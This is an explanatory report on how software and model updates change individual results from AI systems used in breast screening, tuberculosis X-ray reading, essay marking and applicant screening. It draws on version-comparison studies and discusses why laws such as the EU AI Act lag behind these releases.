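# Adopting AI for diagnosis, education and hiring when updates outpace regulators and appeals

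## Diagnostic, school and hiring systems, and why they are updated

Hospitals, schools and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide which scans need a second look, what mark an essay gets and which job applications a recruiter reads. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases, such as mammograms of women who did or did not turn out to have cancer, and applies them to new ones. The developer makes or sells the system. The deployer is the hospital, school or employer that uses it on people, and the affected person is the patient, student or applicant the result is about.

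An update is any change to a system in use that can alter its outputs, whether or not anyone announces it. A version is the exact state of the system (model, settings, instructions and threshold) that produced a given result. Two students who submit essays to the same product a month apart may therefore get results from different versions. A regulator's approval, a teacher's experience and a student's complaint may also each concern a different version.

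### Three people and their scores

In traditional Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the number of radiologists depended on a risk score from Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100. A region that scores 60 or above gives the whole examination the top risk score of 10, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* reports that the developer calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval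 cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Transpara's score is used to allocate radiologists' time, not to make a diagnosis. A disclaimer in ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* warns physicians against managing patients on Transpara's analysis alone. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) found in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI in the MASAI trial caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms.

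Regulators treat Transpara as a medical device. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared its newer version, which also carries the CE mark of conformity with European Union rules. Women being screened notice no difference because the software is used only after the examination, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Whether anyone tells them about it depends on where they live. Texas has required healthcare providers to disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment since January 1, 2026, according to *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, a summary by the law firm AGG. Radiologists disagree about whether disclosure is needed. Of 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten wanted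 patients informed and able to consent, while five saw no need for disclosure as long as a radiologist reviews the result.

The second person is a student in Texas who writes an essay for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state's school examination. The Texas Education Agency has used an automated scoring engine since December 2023. It built the engine from thousands of responses that people had already marked, to reproduce the marks a person would give. The Austin Chronicle reported that the engine marks every English-language essay first and that people then check about a quarter. Essays that fall between two marks or contain unfamiliar language go to a human grader. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the agency's evaluation of its own engine, found that the engine performed poorly on these low-confidence essays, so the routing seems to pick out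 the right ones.

A family that doubts a mark can pay $50 for a rescore, and Texas waives the fee if the mark goes up, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Many schools now request rescores. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), citing the Tribune's figures, reports that the state received 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year before.

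Later, the same student hands in coursework at a university that uses Turnitin, a text-checking service whose detector estimates the percentage of an essay that AI wrote. No regulator clears such a detector before a university buys it. The university decides whether a high percentage leads to a misconduct case, and Turnitin advises against acting on the percentage alone.

The third person applies for a job through an employer's online form. Software from a recruitment-technology company compares the résumé with the job description, or with the résumés of people the employer hired before, and places it in a ranked list. A recruiter with 600 applications might open the top 50. US discrimination law applies to the employer's choices, but no federal agency examines a ranking product before it goes on sale. The applicant usually gets a rejection and no score. In New York City, employers must also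 have a recent bias audit of such tools and notify candidates who live in the city.

### How a score becomes an action

A system's output affects a person when it crosses a threshold, the score above or below which something happens. Lowering the threshold for recalling women after a mammogram catches more cancers but also frightens more healthy women. No threshold avoids both missed cancers and false alarms, and the deployer often chooses which threshold to use.

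From November 2021, only one radiologist read each mammogram that the software scored 5 or lower in the Capital Region of Denmark's screening program. The program raised that cut-off to 7 on May 3, 2022, according to Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. On a scale calibrated like Transpara's, with a tenth of women on each score, this change moves a fifth of all women from two readers to one without any change to the model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, similarly reports that across countries, whether AI raises or lowers the number of women recalled appears to depend on where the operator sets the threshold and how readers settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

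Thresholds can also determine what people see. To reduce false accusations, Turnitin replaced scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk in July 2024, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*.

The job applicant faces a different kind of cut-off, because a place in the top 50 depends on everyone else's score. An update that adds five points to every résumé's score does not change the list, but one that raises only a few rivals' scores can push out an applicant whose own score has not changed. If the employer used a fixed pass mark instead, rivals' scores would not matter, and adding five points to every score could let more applicants through.

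### What can change after adoption

| What changes | Who usually changes it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (retraining) | Developer | The essay detector learns from text by newer chatbots |
| Underlying model | Developer, or the company that supplies the model | The résumé ranker moves to a new language model |
| Instructions | Developer or deployer | An employer tells the ranker to favor recent experience |
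| Threshold | Developer or deployer | A screening program sends more women to a single reader |
| Software that produces the inputs | Equipment or form supplier | A scanner's images, or the fields of an application form, change |

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for changing a model after its initial training. Some change the model's parameters, while others change only the text that accompanies each request or the step that converts raw outputs into probabilities. The list omits output filters and changes to human review, which can also affect what happens to a person.

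Some products use a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until someone replaces it. The Texas engine appears to be of this type, since state officials stress that it does not learn from one response to the next. But an agency can still change other parts of the system, such as the rule that sends doubtful essays to a human.

Other developers update in releases. Transpara 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024 with a redesigned algorithm and training data from more centers and equipment makers. Larsen and colleagues ran it and version 1.7 on the same mammograms and found that some women's scores were higher with the new version and others were lower. Version numbers don't reliably indicate how much the algorithm has changed. According to ScreenPoint, version 1.7.3, used in the German study of AI as a third reader, has the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, used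 in the MASAI trial, but a hospital without access to the code can't verify this.

Turnitin updated its detector on October 14, 2025, and again in February and May 2026 (the May release covered Spanish only). Each time, it told customers that the report would look the same and that old reports would keep their scores unless someone resubmitted the essay. The University of Bristol announced the October update five weeks after it took effect, warning in *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that scores might differ between a draft submitted before the change and a final essay submitted after it. An earlier release, on December 6, 2023, had a bug that let the detector score essays below its minimum length, and Turnitin took nine days to fix it.

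When a marking or résumé tool is built on a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, the tool's developer writes instructions around a model that another company trains and replaces. A school may have a contract with the tool's developer but not with the model's. New models come out quickly. Turnitin's list of models that its Arabic-language detector can detect includes three that OpenAI released between December 2025 and March 2026. Language models tend to mark essays higher than people do, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). If the size of that gap differs between models, replacing the model could shift a whole class's marks while the tool keeps its name and appearance.

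Models can also be updated continuously, with new cases routinely fed back into them. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that if two hospitals retrain their copies of the same system on their own patients, the copies could give different diagnoses for identical symptoms.

A model's inputs can change even when the model itself does not. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied this with shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures a breast lump's stiffness by how fast waves cross it. They built four models from 1,288 patients examined with the original ultrasound software, then applied them to 385 other patients, each measured with both the original software and its successor. The new software gave much higher readings for the same lumps. The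 first measurement averaged 4.80 meters per second with the new software and 2.95 with the original.

Cai and colleagues compared the models using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lump above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
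| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (piecewise regression) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The fourth model failed a calibration check because its predicted probabilities did not match how often lumps proved malignant. So one software update helped two models and harmed another, and the ultrasound company could not have learned this by testing its own product alone. However, the study analysed existing data from only one manufacturer's machines, and the MARS model's decline was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. With readings up by more than 60%, a cut-off chosen under the old software could label many more lumps suspicious, even in a model whose ranking had improved.

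### Drift, or why standing still is no safe default

Even if a cautious hospital refused all updates, its system's performance would still change over time as the people, data or equipment around it changed. This is called drift. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity falls ill with a rare condition and the publicity brings more people to the clinic. A diagnostic model trained on earlier patients may work less well for the new ones.

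*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The team set the system's threshold on data from 2016 and ran it in 2023 at 12 London sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% respectively for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The threshold was out of date, but the system could still rank cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old data and the new. A rise in missed cancers would take much longer to spot than a rise in recalls, since the 9,266 women in the study had only 73 screen-detected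 cancers.

Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two forms of drift that need different remedies. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer stays the same, as when a new scanner produces brighter images. A deployer can often detect this from the inputs alone. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. For example, a polished cover letter may no longer indicate a careful applicant as reliably as it once did, now that chatbots write them. Detecting and correcting concept drift usually requires new cases with known answers, which cost money. In hiring, some of those answers are never available, because employers do not find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

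Drift is the main reason to update an AI detector, because new models keep changing the text it has to recognize. Turnitin's Japanese detector, launched in April 2025, was trained on text from GPT-4 and closely related models, and a copy frozen at that date would now be checking essays from several later generations of models. Student submissions have changed too. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays since October 2025 contained more than 80% AI-generated writing, compared with an average of 3% when its AI detector launched in April 2023. Some of that rise may come from changes to the detector, since the two figures come from different versions.

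### How widely the three sectors use such systems

Kelly and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that breast screening programs had not widely adopted modern AI. But Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it and that other parts of Europe are following.

Schools have moved faster, perhaps because nobody has to approve the product first. Besides using the Texas engine, teachers can choose tools themselves. One is the essay grader CoGrader, which by its own count has more than 100,000 teachers as users, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). The company also announced that its scores came within one point of the official ones on 98.3% of 1,764 STAAR responses, but that is a loose standard when the scale has only a few points.

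In its 2025 Talent Trends survey, the Society for Human Resource Management, a US professional association, found that 43% of organizations used AI for personnel tasks, up from 26% a year earlier. That figure includes uses such as drafting job advertisements, so the share using software to rank applicants must be smaller.

### What responsible adoption would require

Four conditions determine whether a hospital, school or employer can responsibly adopt an AI system that will change before a regulator has reviewed the change and before the people it affects can contest a result. The errors of the version in use must stay within a limit that the deployer set beforehand and could defend to the people affected by them. Someone with no stake in the product must have checked that version, or at least the process that produced it. The affected person must have an appeal that can still change the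 outcome, which for a job applicant means before the employer fills the job. An identifiable person or body must be accountable for any harm the system does.

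## How an update changes individual results

A limit on errors usually applies to an overall rate, such as the share of cancers a screening program misses. An update can lower that rate and still give some people a wrong result when the old version gave them a correct one. A deployer can't tell from accuracy figures how many people this affects.

### Flip rates

Suppose two versions of a system process the same cases, and someone knows the right answer to each. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on updating image classifiers, calls a case a positive flip if the old version was wrong and the new one is right. If the old version was right and the new one is wrong, the case is a negative flip. Dividing each count by the number of cases gives the positive flip rate and the negative flip rate. In all other cases the versions are both right or both wrong,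 which adds nothing to the difference between them. So:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases. It may have corrected 20 wrong results and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 100 wrong results and made 80 right ones wrong, changing 180 people's results in total. To find out which happened, someone has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one.

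Some researchers divide the negative flips only by the cases that the old version got right, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) does for language models. In the second example, this method gives 80 out of 900, or 8.9%, instead of 8%. This is the chance that a person with a correct result would lose it, but subtracting it from the positive flip rate no longer gives the change in accuracy. The paper also found no universal signal that predicts which correct answers an update will break.

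### Two versions of a mammography program

Larsen and colleagues published enough detail to calculate flip rates between Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 for women with cancer. They ran both versions on 117,709 screening examinations of 47,840 women in Norway from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI and found 737 cancers. Doctors diagnosed another 200, known as interval cancers, after the screening, nearly all within two years of an all-clear.

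Transpara gives only a risk score, so in the table the top score of 10 counts as correct for an examination of a woman with cancer.

| Result | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Rose to the top score (positive flip) | 58 | 23 |
| Fell from the top score (negative flip) | 11 | 24 |
| Lower score from both versions | 37 | 87 |
| All cancers | 737 | 200 |

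Among the 737 screen-detected cancers, the positive flip rate is 7.9% (58 cancers) and the negative flip rate is 1.5% (11 cancers). The difference of 6.4 percentage points matches the rise in the share of cancers with the top score, from 87.1% to 93.5%.

The update changed the results for 47 of the 200 interval cancers, although the number with the top score of 10 fell only from 90 to 89. With the new version, 23 cancers (11.5%) gained the top score and 24 (12.0%) lost it. Those 24 were more than a quarter of the 90 that the old version had scored 10.

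Under the MASAI trial's rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read those 24 examinations. Both of the original radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in 20 of them, so a high score might have been the only reason to look again. But the old version probably gave some of its top scores by chance, since it gave a 10 to about a tenth of all examinations, and earlier studies cited by Larsen and colleagues suggest that doctors could have detected only 20% to 30% of interval cancers sooner. Losing a top score does no harm if the mammogram showed no sign of cancer.

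The 11 screen-detected cancers that fell are harder to dismiss, and Larsen and colleagues call them surprising. Three had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade. Of the cancers that rose, 45 had a recorded grade, and nine of those were grade 3. Ten tumors are too few to show that the new version is worse at aggressive cancers. Still, subtracting 11 from 58 treats all cancers as equally important, even though one of the 58 was a grade 1 tumor four millimeters across.

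The update also changed scores for women without cancer. The radiologists had recalled some of them for further tests after 3,071 examinations. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 774 of these false positives (25.2%) and version 2.1 to 963 (31.4%). Nobody knows whether the update would have caused more recalls, because the radiologists worked without it.

Across the 116,772 examinations without cancer, the number with the top score rose from 11,231 to 11,827, or from 96 to 101 per 1,000. This is a net increase of 596. The published tables don't show how many healthy women's scores moved in each direction, so the number of changed results could be much larger.

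Across all examinations, accuracy at a cut-off of 10 fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.8%, because the 596 extra false alarms outnumbered the net gain of 46 detected cancers. Few radiologists would call version 2.1 worse for that reason, since it ranks cancers above healthy cases more reliably (its AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928) and missing a cancer is much worse than requesting an unnecessary second reading. It therefore makes more sense to report flip rates separately for people with and without the disease.

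The counts also depend on the threshold. If Norway had used the Danish program's threshold of 7 for reading by a single radiologist, the update would have reduced screen-detected cancers in the single-reader group from 32 to 10 but increased interval cancers from 61 to 67. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines at two centers, so results at other hospitals could differ.

### Old thresholds on new chest X-ray software

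Where radiologists are scarce, tuberculosis programs use software to read chest X-rays, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested versions 3.1 and 3.9 of a product from the South Korean company Lunit on X-rays of 2,708 people from a screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City. The laboratory test had found tuberculosis in 280 of them.

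At a threshold of 0.217, the old version of the software detected 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 90.4%. It correctly cleared 1,113 of the 2,428 people without tuberculosis, a specificity of 45.8%. The new version tends to give higher scores, with a median of 0.61 instead of 0.35. At the same threshold, it detected 270 people with tuberculosis, 17 more than before, but its specificity fell to 23.1%.

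Of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, the old version would send 542 for an unnecessary test and the new version would send 769. In this sample, the update would add 553 false referrals, about 33 for each additional patient found. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, so a manager who looked only at that measure would have seen an improvement.

Codlin and colleagues then recalibrated the new version to catch 90% of patients again. At the resulting threshold of 0.480, false referrals fell to 568 per 1,000, and the remaining difference from 542 could be chance (p = 0.148). Recalibration therefore prevented most of the unnecessary tests, but the new version no longer caught 17 more patients than the old one. Each version missed 27 people with tuberculosis, and the published totals don't show whether they were the same people.

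The update left the program roughly where it had started because the gain in AUC came mostly from thresholds that detect only 25% to 75% of patients, too few for screening. The gain also varied by group. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72 for men aged 55 or over with a history of tuberculosis but barely changed for women (0.80 and 0.79).

Radiologists had already judged most of these X-rays abnormal before anyone took a sputum sample. In ordinary screening, where most X-rays look normal, either version would probably produce far fewer false referrals per 1,000 people.

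Other updates brought clear gains. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested old and new versions of two competing products, CAD4TB and qXR, on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh. The AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.903 for CAD4TB and from 0.872 to 0.906 for qXR. Both new versions met the World Health Organization's target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which both old versions had missed. The table compares all three products at thresholds that catch about 90% of patients.

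| Update | Threshold, old and new | False referrals per 1,000 people without tuberculosis, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit 3.1 to 3.9 | 0.217, 0.480 | 542, 568 |
| CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 62, 50 | 386, 272 |
| qXR 2 to 3 | 61, 60 | 332, 258 |

The figures show that a clinic couldn't have guessed what each update would do to its threshold. For CAD4TB the right threshold went down, so a clinic that kept the old one would have missed more patients with TB. Version 7 caught only 88.2% of them at a threshold of 58, and it could not have caught more at 62. For qXR, keeping the old threshold would have made almost no difference. The Lunit figures come from different patients, so they don't show that Lunit's product is worse than the other two.

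A clinic that refused the CAD4TB update would have kept sending an extra 114 healthy people per 1,000 for tests. The newer versions also did better than the radiologists in Dhaka. When Qin and colleagues set the thresholds to match the radiologists' sensitivity, CAD4TB 7 and qXR 3 correctly cleared about 76% of people without tuberculosis, compared with the radiologists' 63%.

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of tuberculosis software, concludes that a threshold can't simply be carried from one product, version or setting to another. It cites a South African evaluation of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 caught from under 50% to 89.1% of patients, depending on the product.

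### Language models that mark essays

Medical studies can check a result against a laboratory test or a later diagnosis, but for an essay mark the nearest equivalent is another person's opinion. The few experiments that give the same student work to successive language models mostly measure how much the marks change, not whether the marking improves or worsens. They also use the researchers' own instructions rather than a product that schools buy.

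*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the most detailed study, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each model marked every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

| Update | Average change in mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 (Anthropic) | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 (Anthropic) | −133 |
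| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (Anthropic) | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | −71 |

Two successive updates to Claude Sonnet moved marks in opposite directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' marks would have dropped by 133 points even if they wrote just as well. Yet the new model ranked essays about as well as the old one; its correlation with human marks was 0.53, compared with 0.51 before. The Lunit update similarly changed scores a lot but hardly changed the ranking.

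A shift in marks matters most near a pass mark. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 with Nova Lite, one of the harshest models. Essays that people had passed and the model failed made up 56% of the total. Correcting for the model's average harshness, using 100 essays that people had also marked, cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of essays that people had failed. So about a quarter of the results were still wrong, if the human marks were right. Those marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and each essay had only one set of marks.

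An update can also raise some marks and lower others, which an average doesn't show. For every update, the change in marks per essay had a standard deviation of at least 47 points. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, at least a third of the essays got a higher mark from Opus 4.6, even though the average fell by 19 points.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later GPT-5 gave the same 276 academic finance papers. The mean was almost the same, at 81.92 with GPT-4o and 81.93 with GPT-5, but GPT-5 gave 57.6% of the papers a higher score and 40.6% a lower one. About five papers kept the same score. These were professional researchers' papers, not students' essays, but a university that checked an update by comparing class averages could miss similar changes in individual students' scores.

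The same two models also disagreed when marking computer code, which should be easier to mark consistently. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) reports how they marked 6,081 programming submissions, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4o gave full marks to 2,579 and GPT-5 to 1,843. The average mark fell from 0.511 to 0.414.

Smaller updates may matter less. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on essays by graduate students writing in English as a second language, and also varied the instructions and other settings. In every comparison, at least 81% of scores were within a point of each other, and usually more than 90% were. A one-point margin is loose on a short scale, but nothing like Sunkavalli's 133-point drop appeared.

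Some marks would also change without any update, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used several OpenAI models to grade 23 students' homework five times each. GPT-4.1 gave 15 students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only three, and one student's total varied by 5 points. Users can turn the randomness down to zero in GPT-4.1 but could not in the GPT-5 models tested. A course that upgraded from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could therefore get less repeatable marks, whether or not the average mark changed.

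The same version of a model can give different results on different runs, which makes it harder to count the results an update flips. A researcher who runs each version once can't separate the update's effect from this variation, and would need to run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update. The essay and finance studies averaged three or four runs per model, which reduces this problem without removing it.

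### Language models that screen applicants

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) compared three models on real applications to a summer research program at Purdue University. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each scored about 1,200 applicants' statements out of 18. The highest and lowest of the three scores differed by an average of about 2 points for applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave 13 or more, and by an average of 4 points or more for those below 10.

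Weaker applicants' scores therefore depended more on which model the university used. Part of this pattern may come from sorting applicants by their scores from GPT-5.2, one of the models being compared, since GPT-5.2 can give an applicant a low score when the other models don't. The program's coordinator read the statements and chose the applicants, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many places on the shortlist would have changed with another model. They had to revisit their example scores whenever the model changed.

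*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on hiring, with invented applicants. It used 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Fourteen models decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, with randomness set to zero. The results for three OpenAI models are below.

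| Model | Release | Applicants invited | Invitation gap (white minus Black names) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 1,396 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 points | 908 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points | 1,775 |

If an employer had moved from the first model to the second, at least 43% of all applicants would have gone from invited to rejected. Moving to the third would have reversed the decision for at least 30%. These figures are minimums because the invitation rates show only the net change. They apply to yes-or-no decisions, not to ranked lists, where only changes in the order matter.

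The gap between racial groups changed direction and then became too small to distinguish from zero. But the name alone changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The later model favored the white-sounding name in 871 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 904, so the differences nearly canceled out, and an audit that compared only group averages would find no racial bias. Another applicant gaining an interview because of a name would not help the applicant who lost one for the same reason.

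None of these can be called positive or negative flips, because nobody knows which of the invented applicants would have done the job well. OpenAI also released other models between these three, so the table doesn't show the effect of a single update.

Ratings can differ more between models than between runs of the same model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had several chatbots rate résumés repeatedly. Ratings changed significantly across runs in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, by 9.1 points at most. Switching from the fast to the slow version of Google's Gemini lowered the average rating of one underqualified résumé by nearly 30 points. Google offered these versions as alternatives, not as an old and a new release, but a recruiter could switch between them just as easily as between releases.

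### When the measure of error changes

All these comparisons depend on someone deciding what counts as an error. Developers and hospitals increasingly leave that decision to a second AI model, called a judge. An update to the judge can change the measured error rate even if the system it checks stays the same.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be by auditing three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording or transcript of the consultation. AI models identified possible errors in 565 notes, and a panel of other model runs checked each one against the transcript. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

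Fox and colleagues then had one judge model review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, again under a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

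The share of confirmed errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, as 902 verdicts changed from rejected to confirmed and none changed the other way. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital that compared last year's error rate under the first instruction with this year's under the second would conclude that its scribe had got much worse, although the notes had not changed.

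Neither figure is the true error rate. The panel seems to have rejected real errors under the strict instruction. Two clinicians reviewed 13 of the more important rejected cases without knowing the panel's verdict, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But under the lenient instruction, the panel also counted minor and arguable points that many doctors would let pass.

Changing the reviewers affected the total number of confirmed errors much less than changing the instruction did, but it still altered individual verdicts. The strict judge alone confirmed 121 errors, and the full panel confirmed 134. It confirmed 38 errors that the judge had not, and rejected 25 that the judge had confirmed. The share of notes with a confirmed error stayed at 27.8%, because five notes gained a confirmed error and five others no longer had one.

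A hospital can keep its own instruction fixed, but it may not control the model behind the judge. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that when a vendor updates that model, the hospital has a new version of the judge even if the product's name is the same. The scribes' versions can be just as hard to identify. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three products, so they could record only the dates on which they collected the notes.

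## Why rules and enforcement lag behind releases

A developer can install an update that changes thousands of people's results overnight. An outsider who wants to check the new version has to learn that it exists, obtain its results and have the legal power to act on them. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe how technology tends to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it.

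### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on this problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules, which often fail because they address a "snapshot" of a technology that has since changed. This lag can leave a technology with an outdated rule or no rule at all. New York City passed its law on hiring software in December 2021, nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No rule covers the AI detectors that universities buy.

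The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma can arise even with a product that hardly changes, such as leaded petrol. People who understand the harm well can still face the pacing problem. For example, tuberculosis programs know that a new version of their X-ray software may need a new threshold, but someone still has to test each version.

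Frequently updated software fits Collingridge's dilemma only in part. The developer can still change it cheaply after thousands of hospitals have come to rely on it. But evidence about one version may not hold for the next, so knowledge of the software's effects keeps falling behind its releases.

Delays can occur in writing a rule, checking each version of an AI system against it, or enforcing it against companies that ignore it. These delays have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. For example, hiring more inspectors does not make a law take effect sooner.

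### How long the rules take

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Laws covering hiring, education and medical software have moved more slowly, and some have moved backwards.

| Law | Passed | Duties first due | Position in late 2026 |
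|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (hiring) | December 2021 | January 2023 | City has enforced it since July 2023 |
| Colorado AI Act (hiring, education, health care and other fields) | May 2024 | February 2026 | Legislature repealed it in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, hiring and education | June 2024 | August 2026 | Duties start December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | June 2024 | August 2027 | Duties start August 2, 2028 |
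| Illinois, House Bill 3773 (employment) | August 2024 | January 2026 | In force, but without detailed rules on notices |

The EU postponed its duties for AI systems used in hiring and education by 16 months. At the rate of its recent updates, Turnitin's detector would change four or five times in that period. Google would release about 40 models at its autumn pace, but that figure exaggerates the problem because many of those models differ in size and price and don't replace one another, and few schools or employers would switch to each one.

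The EU's AI Act classes many systems that screen job applicants or assess students as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates when these duties take effect. According to the law firm Garrigues, the EU published the amendment on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline of August 2.

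The argument for the delay is that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the new dates give the EU's standardization committee time to publish them. The standards will set out how to meet the Act's requirements, and a system that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Without them, each developer would have to interpret the Act's general wording for itself, and two developers of similar résumé rankers could reach different conclusions. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, describes the amendments as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with acknowledged implementation problems.

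Missing standards only partly explain the dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the European Commission planned to start the duties six months after confirming that standards or equivalent guidance were available, or 12 months after for AI in products. December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible dates, but the final law made them fixed. Fixed dates help companies plan, but even if the standards are ready early in 2027, applicants and students will have to wait until December for the duties to start.

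European lawmaking varies in speed. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption, while the amendments that postponed it took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Postponing a duty is easier than writing one, and the heads of more than 40 European companies had called for a two-year pause in an open letter in July 2025. The amendments also strengthened some oversight by giving the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

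The rules for AI in hospitals could also change, because the Commission will be able to limit how far the AI Act applies where product laws already contain similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Diagnostic software would still need to meet medical device law, but no such law covers résumé rankers or essay markers.

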